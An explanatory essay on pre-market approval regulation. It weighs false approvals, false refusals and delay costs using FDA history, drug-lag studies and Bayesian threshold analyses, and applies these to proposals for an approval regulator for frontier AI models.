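# Weighing the errors of pre-market approval, from drug lag to frontier AI

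## What approval power is and how it can go wrong

Under pre-market approval, a company may not sell a product until a government agency has studied the results of required tests and agreed to the sale. Governments use it for products such as medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors. The best-known agency that does this is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may be sold in the United States. Dozens of national and regional regulators, including the European Medicines Agency, do similar work elsewhere.

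Critics of the FDA accuse it of killing people by delay, because patients die while a good drug waits for approval. Its defenders credit it with preventing disasters, above all thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in countries where it was sold. Both sides can point to real cases, and economists have spent half a century trying to quantify them. The dispute now matters outside medicine because some AI researchers, and at least one head of an AI company, have asked for a regulator with similar power over the most capable AI models. The record of drug regulation can help us judge whether any agency should have that power.

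### Testing joined to a veto

People have used "an FDA for AI" to mean anything from a licensing office to a product label. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines it more precisely as approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a firm to test a product before taking some further step, such as releasing it, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. Approval power is therefore the legal authority to forbid a product's release until a regulator has evaluated the required tests and approved the product.

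The testing requirements and the veto reinforce each other. An agency that can refuse a product can also dictate how trials are run, because a company whose trial falls short gets no licence. The veto also changes what companies do long before the agency uses it. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would have gathered on its own, so the company tests more. A drug company also has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency, because it will submit further applications and it earns more from its newest products than from its old ones, partly due to patents.

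Companies behave differently once their product is approved. The FDA often approves a drug on the understanding that its maker will run more studies afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of 85 such commitments for drugs approved in 2008, of which companies had fulfilled 26 five years later. Some of the rest may have needed more than five years, but the figure fits the idea that a regulator has less power to make companies run tests once it has granted approval.

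They also point out that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments before the agency's decision, and comparatively little from the decision itself. Hiring more reviewers shortens the wait for a decision but does not make the trials shorter or less expensive.

Most of the rules that governments have written or proposed for AI meet only half of the definition of approval power. California's Senate Bill 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) expects to matter well beyond the state, is a case of filed disclosure. Developers must publish how they handle catastrophic risks, but no official can refuse a release because what they publish is alarming. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government but gave nobody the power to veto a release.

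Conformity checks are closer to approval power. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. But the assessor checks whether the system meets a written standard, and for many systems the provider may do the assessment itself. An approval regulator judges the evidence on each product and may refuse the product even if the paperwork is complete.

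Under liability, a firm needs nobody's permission to start selling, but a court can make it pay for harm that has already happened. The prospect of paying may make the firm careful. Removal after release also lets firms sell without permission, but the government can pull a product once it looks dangerous. In September 2026 a US senator tried to fast-track a bill that would have let the government shut down AI systems in this way. A single objection from a fellow Republican stopped it, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026).

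These can be used together. The FDA inspects factories, collects reports of side effects, orders label changes and takes approved drugs off the market, and patients can still sue. So a set of rules that includes a veto should usually be compared with the same rules without the veto, rather than with no rules at all. On that comparison, supporters tend to underestimate how hard it is to prove the case for a veto, and opponents tend to overestimate the damage it does, at least where the other rules already require much of the testing.

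### How the FDA acquired its powers

Congress built up the FDA's authority in steps, usually after a scandal. Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, federal chemists could act against misleading labels but could not block a medicine before it was sold. Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes a 1916 case in which they tested a popular "snake oil" liniment and found that it was mostly mineral oil. Its seller paid a $20 fine.

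In 1937 a badly formulated liquid antibiotic, Elixir Sulfanilamide, poisoned more than 100 Americans, many of them children. Basic safety tests would have exposed the danger, but no law required them. A year later Congress gave the FDA the power to review a drug's safety before sale. This power was weaker than today's because an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected.

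The 1962 amendments, which followed thalidomide, required companies to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, in addition to the existing requirement to prove that it was safe. They also required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a company could go ahead if the agency didn't object. Approval power in the full sense therefore dates from 1962, which is why so many attempts to measure its downsides compare the years before and after.

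The last relevant change was the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992. Drug companies agreed to pay fees, which let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted goals for review times. By 1997 it aimed to act on 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within twelve.

Those user-fee deadlines cover only the last stage before approval. A company first tests a new molecule on animals. It then needs the FDA's permission to begin trials on people, which run in phases. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to a small number of volunteers, usually healthy ones, to look for basic toxicity. In Phases II and III, they give it to growing numbers of patients to find out whether it works and what harm it does. The review clock starts only when the company sends the results to the agency in an enormous dossier. Studies after approval are called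 Phase IV. Because the human trials take years, a faster review can get a drug to patients months sooner, but seldom more than that.

### Four bad outcomes

A *false approval* lets through a product that turns out to be harmful or useless. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Approving a useless product is also an error, because a patient who takes it may go without something better.

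A *false refusal* keeps out a product that would have done more good than harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that a heart drug would prevent one death in every hundred patients, but its main trial shows no benefit through bad luck and the agency turns it down. The company abandons the drug and nobody runs another trial. Real examples are hard to name because a refusal cuts off the evidence that could have exposed the mistake, whereas after a bad approval millions of patients supply that evidence. A count of known errors will therefore include too few false refusals, but nobody knows how many are missing.

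*Delay cost* is the benefit lost while a good product waits for an approval that it eventually gets. From 1965, British doctors could prescribe propranolol, the first widely used beta blocker, for the chest pain of angina, but the FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973. Unlike the two errors above, delay would affect every good product even if the regulator decided every case correctly, because tests take time.

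The fourth loss is products that nobody develops or submits because approval costs too much. In medicine this is called *drug loss*. For example, a small company with a promising molecule for a rare disease may never begin trials because they would cost more than the sales could repay. Javorsky wants an FDA for AI, but she thinks the expense shuts many small and medium-sized companies out of drug development, and that these are often the ones with the breakthroughs. She also holds over-strict rules partly responsible for how little nuclear energy the world uses. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. Regulation can't explain all of that decline, because chemists had made the easier discoveries first and each new drug has to improve on a growing number of existing ones.

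The statistical names for the two errors are confusing because their meaning depends on the tester's starting assumption, or "null hypothesis". A type I error, or false positive, is the rejection of a null hypothesis that is in fact true. In a drug trial, the null hypothesis is that the drug does nothing, so a false positive is a worthless drug that seems to work, and it leads to a false approval. People who screen for danger start by assuming there is none. When they test whether an AI model can help build a weapon, the null hypothesis is that it can't, so a false positive is a harmless model that looks dangerous, and it leads to a false refusal. Two experts can therefore agree that a regulator should have fewer false positives and want opposite things. "False approval" and "false refusal" mean the same thing in every field because they name the decision rather than the test result. In the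 drug literature, "type I error" means a false approval and "type II error" means a false refusal.

### The call for an FDA for AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In this debate, a catastrophic failure is one that kills people on a vast scale, for example because a model helped someone make and release a biological weapon, or one that leaves humans unable to regain control of AI systems. A recall might come too late, or be impossible once people have copied the model's files.

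The proposal is older than today's models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, traces it to 2017 and quotes its main advocates. *An FDA for Algorithms*, by the legal scholar Andrew Tutt, likened opaque algorithms to complex drugs, whose workings are also hard to see from outside. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell later wanted drug-style trials, with trigger points that would exempt ordinary code from the full process.

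In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked US senators for an agency with approval power over AI. It would license any effort above a certain scale of capability, require models to pass specific tests before release, and require outside audits. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and frequent critic of the AI companies, asked for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would balance risks and benefits. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discusses a licence for wide deployment and possibly another for development, which would require approval before a model is built.

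Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson opposed requiring approval for AI because they thought it would cause stagnation and end the United States' lead in computing. The AI Now Institute objected because it worried that companies would learn to meet the agency's requirements only on paper, or would capture the agency, while officials neglected laws they could already enforce. Carpenter and Ezell take no side on whether approval has been good for medicine, but they doubt that simply copying it would suit frontier AI, which may lack the conditions that make it workable for drugs.

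In the summer of 2026, the White House's departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said "There will not be an FDA for AI." He thought such an agency would slow progress. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) notes that only weeks earlier the government had forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of its Mythos model and paused an OpenAI launch. A government that stops releases case by case has a veto but no testing regime, so companies can't know in advance what evidence would satisfy it. That may well make planning harder for them than an agency would.

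Other proposals fall in between. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested an industry-funded standards body to which companies would submit models up to 30 days before release. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The body would be an approval regulator only if it could refuse a model that did badly. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, did not publish it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, would rely on independent standard-setters and auditors instead of an agency.

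Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his part in founding modern AI, took the opposite side in October. On a podcast, he called for an approval system like the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). He doesn't want AI stopped, and in the interview he compared regulation to a steering wheel more than to a brake (虎嗅网, 2026, *Hinton最新访谈*). Within about a week, he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, had joined 400 scientists in an open letter calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

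Hinton also said, in remarks reported in 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), that convincing the FDA about a new drug takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement. He cited the sum to show how seriously medicine takes safety, but critics of the FDA cite similar sums to explain why good drugs never get made. When Javorsky made her case for an AI regulator, a frontier system cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build and looked likely to cost billions before long, so a billion dollars of testing could cost as much as the model itself. The largest developers could pay that, but the expense might keep a smaller one from ever starting.

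## Working out when a refusal is worth its cost

The value of a billion dollars of testing depends on how much harm it prevents. To judge a regulator's power to approve or refuse products, we need a way to compare that harm with the cost of testing. The simplest place to start is a single yes-or-no decision about one product.

If the product is safe, its release brings a benefit B. If it is dangerous, its release brings a loss L. A refusal brings neither. The regulator puts the probability of danger at p, so release is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average. That is more than zero when

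p < B/(B + L)

Let B be the benefit of approving a safe product and L the harm of approving a dangerous one. When the two are equal, the regulator should approve anything that is more likely safe than dangerous. With invented values of B = 100 and L = 300, the regulator should refuse if the probability of danger is above 25%. If L is 9,900, that threshold falls to 1%. The regulator has to measure B and L in the same unit, such as years of healthy life, and people who agree about a product's risks may still disagree about how to do this. The rule also treats the decision as final, although a real regulator can often ask for another test.

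### The value of a whole approval system

An agency with approval power reviews every product in its field, and its reviews take time and are sometimes wrong. Compared with free release, meaning the same recalls and lawsuits but no veto, the approval system adds, per product submitted,

V = q(1 − m)L − (1 − q)fB − D

Here q is the share of products that are dangerous. The miss rate, m, is the share of dangerous products that the review approves, so the first term is the harm that the review prevents. The false-refusal rate, f, is the share of good products that the review refuses, and the second term is the benefit lost by refusing them. D is the average loss from delay per product submitted. The formula leaves out dangerous products that the review approves because they would reach the market under either system.

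Suppose, again with invented numbers, that B is 100, D is 5 and one product in ten is dangerous. The review misses 20% of the dangerous products and refuses 10% of the good ones. If L is 300, the review prevents harm worth 24, while false refusals subtract 9 and delay subtracts 5, so V is +10. If L is 150, the review prevents harm worth 12 and V is −2. V is zero when L is 175.

In the losing case, the agency is still right to refuse the products it does. Of every 100 products submitted, it refuses eight dangerous ones and nine good ones, so a refused product has a 47% chance of being dangerous, which is above the 40% threshold for refusal when L is 150. The refusals alone add 3 per product submitted, but the waiting subtracts 5. An agency can therefore make sensible individual decisions and still do more harm than good, because everyone has to wait for them.

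The wait in this example is fairly short. Of every 100 products, 81 are good and get approved, so a D of 5 means each of those 81 loses about 6% of its benefit. For a product that would have been equally useful in each of ten years, that is a delay of about seven months.

The formula has gaps. A company that expects a strict review may drop a dangerous product before anyone outside hears of it, and this benefit of approval won't appear in any count of refusals. The company may also drop a good product because the trials cost too much, which is drug loss. For AI, L could be catastrophic, and a refused model might reappear in another country, in which case the refusal would prevent less harm than it seems to.

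### Strictness against better evidence

An agency wants both m and f to be low, but with a given amount of evidence it can lower one only by raising the other. For example, it could cut m to zero by refusing everything. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) work with a simple clinical trial that shows how steep the trade-off is.

Half the patients in this trial get the new drug and half get a placebo or the existing treatment. Researchers divide the difference between the two groups' average results by the amount it would typically vary by chance. The regulator approves the drug if this ratio exceeds a critical value, usually 1.96, which a useless drug would exceed by chance 2.5% of the time. If "dangerous" means useless with side effects, m is 2.5%. The false-refusal rate depends on how many patients take part and how well a good drug works. Montazerhodjat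 and Lo assume that a good drug improves the result by one-eighth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with ordinary differences between patients.

They give the trial sizes for the two rows below with a miss rate of 2.5%. The other rows follow from the same equations.

| Patients in each group | Miss rate (m) | False-refusal rate (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,150 | 10% | 4% |
| 1,150 | 2.5% | 15% |
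| 1,150 | 1% | 25% |
| 1,664 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 1,664 | 1% | 10% |

A regulator needs better evidence to approve fewer bad drugs and refuse fewer good ones at the same time. With 1,150 patients in each group of a trial, cutting the share of bad drugs approved from 2.5% to 1% raises the share of good drugs refused from 15% to 25%. With 1,664 in each group, the regulator can approve only 1% of bad drugs and still refuse fewer than 15% of good ones.

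But better evidence raises D, because it takes time to collect. Montazerhodjat and Lo put the loss from each extra patient per group at 0.004% of everything a good drug would achieve, because the trial lasts slightly longer and all future patients wait. At that rate, the 514 extra patients per group reduce a good drug's benefit by about 2%, but they also lower f by ten percentage points if the regulator leaves the bar at 2.5%. That is worthwhile, but each further patient improves the evidence less than the one before, and eventually the harm from delay outweighs the gain in accuracy.

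### A different bar for each disease

The same 2.5% convention applies to drugs for mild anaemia and for pancreatic cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that statisticians brought such figures into medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good batch does much less damage. They asked what the figure would be if a regulator chose it to minimise expected harm to present and future patients.

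Their method is Bayesian, meaning it starts from a probability based on what people know before the trial (the "prior") and updates it with the trial's results. They give a prior of 50% to each of two hypotheses: that the drug does nothing for the disease and has side effects, or that it works.

Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated the costs from a study of the burden of disease in the United States in 2010. Such studies score the severity of a condition from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. Mild anaemia scores 0.005 and terminal cancer without medication scores 0.519. To calculate the cost per patient of refusing a drug that works, they added the year's deaths from each disease to the years that people lived with disability, weighted by severity, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The same calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment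 gave 0.07, which they used as the cost per patient of approving a useless drug, whatever the disease.

The one-product rule then gives the best critical value, with B as the severity of the disease and L as 0.07. For pancreatic cancer, with a severity of 0.71, B/(B + L) is 91%, so the regulator should approve a drug unless it is at least 91% likely to be useless. For prostate cancer, with a severity of 0.05, the threshold is about 42%. The critical value is the trial result that moves the drug's probability of being useless from the initial 50% to the threshold. Finally, the regulator should increase the planned number of patients until the delay from one more would outweigh the extra accuracy.

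| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 27.9% is the share of useless drugs that would pass, not the share of approved drugs that would be useless, which is about 22% given the 50% prior. Under the usual 2.5% bar, with 1,150 patients in each group, only about 3% of approved drugs would be useless, but patients would lose 15% of the good drugs.

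The analysis supported a looser threshold than 2.5% for 20 of its 25 diseases. The other five were prostate cancer, breast cancer, chronic kidney disease, diabetes and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and the last two alone had about 56 million cases in the United States. Whether the 2.5% threshold is too strict therefore depends on the disease. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges instead of single figures, such as 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

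Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards from a trial design to the disease severity that would justify it. A 2.5% threshold with 1,150 patients in each group is the best choice only if the disease has a severity of about 0.02. A regulator who applied this design to every disease would in effect be treating the approval of a useless drug as about four times as bad as the refusal of a good one.

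Lo and several colleagues later applied the method to ten trials run by the Alliance for Clinical Trials in Oncology, a US research network. Lo told Outsourcing-Pharma's *Clinical trial study design* (2017) that patients with a terminal illness and no existing therapy might happily accept a bigger risk of a false positive. The best bar was between 11.8% and 47.5% in seven of the trials and below 2.5% in the other three. The highest was for a trial in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. That trial was planned with 400 patients and a 5% bar, but the best design under the method had 104 patients and a 47.5% bar, which gives a useless drug almost an even chance of passing. For prostate cancer, the best bar was 20.4% in a trial of late-stage patients and 0.9% in one of the early-stage trials, so even setting one bar per disease may be too crude.

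### How far to trust the numbers

The best bar depends heavily on the 50% prior. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that a prior of 60% would raise it for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%, which means the regulator would approve a drug even if patients who took it did very slightly worse than those who didn't. With a prior of 20%, their equations give a bar of about 7%. The later cancer study started with a prior of 35%, and lowering that to 20% cut the best bar for brain cancer in general from 48% to 19%. Nobody knows the prior for a particular drug to within ten points, so writing 27.9% into a rule would be unwise.

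The 2015 analysis also in effect assumes that every effective drug is a cure, because it sets the harm of refusing one equal to the whole burden of the disease. Few drugs for pancreatic cancer come close to that. If an effective drug relieved three-tenths of the burden, the same equations would give a threshold of about 8%. If it relieved one-tenth, they would give about 3.5%, which is close to current practice. The cancer study was more realistic because it counted the extra months of life that a drug might bring. Its threshold for pancreatic cancer was still 26.6%, partly because it allowed for how slowly such trials enrol patients. It therefore seems fairly safe to say that the threshold for the deadliest diseases should be looser than 2.5%, but it is less clear how much looser.

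In the 2015 analysis, side effects are the only harm a bad drug does after approval. But a patient who takes a useless drug may also miss a better treatment, and will probably pay for the useless one. The two hypotheses also exclude a drug that works but is dangerous. Vioxx relieved pain, so a trial that measured only pain relief would have passed it, however many patients enrolled. On the other hand, Montazerhodjat and Lo lower their thresholds by assuming that every useless drug has side effects, which they acknowledge is a worst case.

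They also assume that companies would develop the same drugs whatever the bar. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that the FDA is far too conservative, thinks this makes their estimate of the damage too low. In a comment reprinted with a translation in HeadSalon's *[译文]FDA让你死得更安全*, he says that larger trials are more expensive, so companies bring fewer new drugs to be tested. The analysis does omit this, but a looser bar could also do harm by changing what companies develop. If nearly half of useless glioblastoma drugs would pass, testing drugs that probably don't work becomes profitable. The prior probability that a drug works then falls, and the loose bar is no longer the best one. Lo and his colleagues on the cancer study recognised this danger and suggested approvals that expire unless further data confirm that the drug works. Companies have been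 slow to finish the follow-up studies they promise, but they would have a much stronger reason to finish them if the approval would otherwise lapse.

Finally, the FDA is less rigid than a uniform 2.5% bar implies. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the agency already accepts a higher risk of failure in drugs for patients with few other options, though these case-by-case decisions are difficult to explain. The 5% bar in the glioblastoma trial is one sign of this flexibility. The analysis is therefore better evidence against a uniform rule than against the FDA's actual record. Tomas Philipson and other economists have studied that record more directly by estimating what patients gained from faster reviews.

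### The FDA's 2026 draft guidance

In January 2026 the FDA moved some way towards this approach. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance that the agency had promised industry under the user-fee programme, sets out how companies may use Bayesian methods for a trial's main conclusion. The FDA had already approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, in 2022 after a Bayesian Phase III trial whose main analysis formally included the Phase II data.

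In a conventional trial, the 2.5% limit remains the norm. A Bayesian trial succeeds if the probability that the drug's benefit exceeds some minimum is above a threshold, and the draft sets out several ways to choose that threshold. The company can set it so that a useless drug would still pass only 2.5% of the time. It can instead take the probability at face value, so that if the drug is 98% likely to work, the question is whether a 2% chance that it doesn't is acceptable for this disease. Or it can choose the criterion that minimises expected loss, counting the harm both from approving an ineffective drug and from not approving an effective one. This third option is essentially what Montazerhodjat and Lo proposed. The draft mentions the seriousness of the disease and the availability of other treatments as factors that might count.

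The FDA's draft guidance is not binding and contains no figures for the losses. A company also needs the agency's agreement before abandoning the 2.5% limit. But in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek say the agency makes "a major break from the past" by no longer insisting on the limit when a trial draws on substantial earlier evidence. They see the logic of this change, since the 2.5% is the chance of passing a drug that has no effect, and it means less when there is already good reason to think the drug has one.

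Some statisticians would go further. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) reports Frank Harrell's objection that tying a Bayesian analysis to the old error rate at all causes confusion. A regulator with a trial result wants to know how likely this drug is to work, whereas the old error rate measures how often useless drugs would pass. For pancreatic cancer, that was the difference between 22% and 27.9%.

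Drug companies generally welcomed the draft and asked for more worked examples, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The companies have an interest in it because they propose the prior. Gelman and his colleagues worry about priors that favour the drug, and the jump from 27.9% to 51.2% shows how much difference a little optimism can make. They want companies to state the prior openly, in a form that lets reviewers see how much it affects the result. They would also like the FDA to use Bayesian methods in its own approval decisions, and they cite a survey of 912 applications in which the agency did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning. The draft guidance is written for companies and does not require the FDA to publish how it weighs a false approval against a false refusal.

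## Measuring how much later, and how many fewer, drugs arrived

The worked examples used an invented number for the loss from delay. Researchers have tried to measure the real loss in medicine since the early 1970s, when critics of the FDA began to complain of a "drug lag", which is how much later a drug reaches patients than it would have in another country or under other rules. They have compared the years before and after the 1962 amendments, compared the United States with other countries, and timed the FDA's reviews.

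### Before and after 1962

Between 1951 and 1962, drug companies in the United States introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities a year, meaning drugs whose active molecule had not been sold before. Between 1963 and 1970 the average was 16. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published a model of how many would have appeared without the 1962 amendments. He assumed that companies introduce more drugs after demand grows, and he measured demand by such things as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) gives the result as 41 new drugs a year, so Peltzman put the loss at 25 a year, or about 60%.

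Congress had passed the law to keep useless drugs out, so the drop in new drugs would be good news if the missing ones were all useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, they would have bought less of each new drug as they learned the truth. He compared demand for drugs soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference. Ratings by hospitals, state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association also put the share of ineffective new drugs below 10%, both before and after the law.

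He then added up the gains and losses, which Seidman summarises in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. Consumers saved about $100 million a year that they would have spent on ineffective drugs. They lost $300–400 million because of fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because existing drugs faced less competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions.

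All of this rests on what people paid, which is a poor guide to health. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, agrees with Peltzman that approval costs more than it is worth, but notes that worthless and even harmful patent medicines once sold extremely well. The finding about steady demand has a similar weakness because, as Seidman says, a doctor without large controlled trials learns little from experience, so a useless drug could keep selling for years.

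### Other explanations for the fall

Peltzman's model accounted only for demand, and he blamed the law for everything the model failed to predict. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, lists other possible reasons for the fall in new drugs. Chemists may have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s. Toxicology had improved, so companies might have run longer and more expensive tests even if no law required them. Thalidomide had also frightened companies and doctors. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that this fear alone would have reduced the number of adventurous drugs, even if the FDA's staff had stopped work for two years. New drugs had also become less common in Britain, France and Germany.

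FDA officials at first said that the number of truly important new drugs had been stable for 22 years and that only trivial ones had disappeared. Peltzman replied that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a statistically significant change. Sales also count against the claim. Drugs introduced between 1957 and 1961 made up 20% of the market at the end of that period, but those introduced between 1967 and 1971 made up only 5.5%. If only trivial drugs had disappeared, new drugs' share of sales should have fallen much less than their number, but it fell slightly more.

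A shortage of discoveries left to make was harder to rule out. The economist Martin Baily had tried to separate its effect from that of regulation by using the number of recent drugs to estimate how many of the possible discoveries had already been made. Both seemed to matter. But when Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the effect of past discoveries was no longer statistically significant, so they used Britain as a control instead.

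British companies drew on the same science, and thalidomide had harmed British babies, so these two explanations should apply to Britain at least as strongly. But Britain began to review the safety of drugs before sale only in 1963, and it did not require formal proof that they worked until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues measured how many new drugs each country's industry discovered per dollar of research. New drugs were becoming harder to find in both countries, but between 1960–61 and 1966–70 this measure fell about sixfold in the United States, where the law was stricter, and about threefold in Britain.

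After allowing for the British trend, they estimated that regulation had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3. If companies would have spent the same amount on research without the amendments, there would have been about 29 to 37 new drugs a year instead of 16, so the law kept out 13 to 21 a year rather than Peltzman's 25. This is a rough calculation. The British comparison may understate the effect of American law, because British companies also developed drugs with American buyers in mind. The British figures also begin in 1960, so the comparison includes only two years from before the amendments.

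### Comparing the United States with Britain

The pharmacologist William Wardell studied existing drugs, so he did not have to guess about drugs that were never developed. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) recorded when each new drug in nine areas of medicine went on sale in the two countries between 1962 and 1971. A later update, *The drug lag*, did the same for 1977 to 1987.

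| | Britain, 1962–71 | US, 1962–71 | Britain, 1977–87 | US, 1977–87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs sold in both countries that arrived here first | 43 | 25 | 114 | 41 |
| Average lead for those drugs | 2.8 years | 2.4 years | 5.1 years | 2.4 years |
| Drugs sold only here | 77 | 21 | 70 | 54 |

By the 1980s, nearly as many drugs were available only in the United States as only in Britain, but most drugs available in both countries still reached Britain first. Britain's lead was longest for respiratory drugs, at 5.1 years, and shortest for drugs against infection, at 0.8 years. The overall lag was 1.9 years both from 1978 to 1982 and from 1983 to 1987.

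Having more drugs doesn't necessarily make patients better off, so Wardell also reviewed the medical evidence on individual drugs. He concluded that British patients had gained more than they lost. Britain had suffered somewhat more harm from new drugs, he found, but this was small compared with the harm older drugs were already doing.

His strongest example was the beta blockers. The FDA first approved propranolol in 1968, but only for a few minor uses. It was slow to approve the drug for angina and had not approved it for high blood pressure by 1975, although British specialists used it widely for both. British doctors could also prescribe practolol and oxprenolol. These had less effect on the lungs and heart, so some patients with asthma or heart failure who couldn't tolerate propranolol could take them.

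At a hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson told Peltzman that he had no case unless he could name one significant drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman mentioned the two beta blockers but would not vouch for them, because he was not a pharmacologist. He added that his argument depended just as much on drugs that nobody had developed. An FDA official testified that he knew of no important foreign drug "known to be safe and effective" that was missing from the American market. Seidman points out that this was nearly a tautology, since the FDA considered a drug known to be safe and effective only when the evidence was good enough for approval. A year later the head of the FDA's drug bureau took back part of that testimony and conceded that some of the missing drugs offered gains in safety, effectiveness and convenience.

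### Lives lost to the lag

Several writers have estimated how many deaths the lag caused. Wardell estimated that practolol could save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it properly in patients who had had heart attacks. But the drug also injured patients in Britain. Gieringer lists about 1,000 claims of harm there, 100 of them severe. Wardell knew the drug was toxic but still thought its benefits clearly outweighed its harms for high-risk patients.

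Gieringer made a similar calculation for timolol, another beta blocker, which the FDA approved for preventing second heart attacks in November 1981. Seven months earlier, a trial had shown that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, so he estimated that the delay caused 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. Some evidence for beta blockers in such patients had existed since 1974, and if the delay is counted from then, the estimate rises to between 45,000 and 70,000 deaths.

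The larger figure is much weaker because it relies on hindsight. Early evidence often turns out to be wrong. Wardell had also counted Britain's four-year lead with clofibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats, as a distinct advantage if the drug prevented vascular disease. A large American trial then found no support for using it in patients who had already had a heart attack. A fair estimate of the harm from waiting for proof has to include drugs like clofibrate as well as the beta blockers.

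Later accounts have also inflated some of these figures. Britain had nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping pill, five years before the FDA approved any drug of its type for sleep. Econlib cites Wardell as estimating that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because of the delay. In Wardell's own calculation, 3,700 was the number of accidental deaths from all sedatives and sleeping pills over those five years. He thought that earlier approval, with vigorous promotion and official backing, would have prevented about a third of them, or roughly 1,200. That would still be a serious loss from the absence of one sleeping pill, and he believed the official count of poisonings was far too low.

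### Why companies file in one country first

A drug's approval date in a country depends on when the company applies there and how long the regulator takes. A company may apply first where it has its laboratories, or where it expects the highest price. Two countries could therefore approve the same drug two years apart even if their regulators worked at the same speed.

This objection doesn't explain much of the early American lag. The United States was a huge market with a large drug industry, so companies had good reason to launch there early. In *Rx*, Wardell lists drugs that American companies developed but still sold abroad first. The United States was the 15th country to get the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin and the 39th to get the antibiotic cephalexin. Some of the delay came from companies filing late, but they did so partly because the FDA wanted more trials.

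The objection matters more for recent comparisons, in which the United States usually comes first. Nicholas Downing and colleagues compared decisions from 2001 to 2010 and found that the FDA took a median of 322 days to approve a new drug, compared with 366 for the European Medicines Agency and 393 for Health Canada. Of the drugs that both the United States and Europe approved, 64% reached the United States first. For drugs that both the United States and Canada approved, the share was 86%. Canada's median review was only about ten weeks longer than the FDA's, so much of its lag probably came from companies applying there later.

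*Availability and Affordability of Drugs With a Conditional Approval* found a bigger gap among 13 medicines that the European agency had approved early, on incomplete evidence. The FDA had approved nine of them, a median of 355 days before Europe, while Canada's approvals came a median of 29 days after Europe's. But the sample is small, and these are drugs for patients with few other options, which the FDA tends to approve fastest.

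### How long the FDA takes

Measuring how long reviews took avoids the question of where companies file. In 1962 the FDA took about seven months to approve a new chemical entity, and by the late 1960s it took 27. In 1979 congressional auditors found that new drug applications took an average of 34 months, although the law allowed six. They also found that regulators in four of five foreign countries were 6 to 18 months faster. Reforms in the early 1980s cut the American average for important new drugs to about 19 months, and the user-fee deadlines later cut it further.

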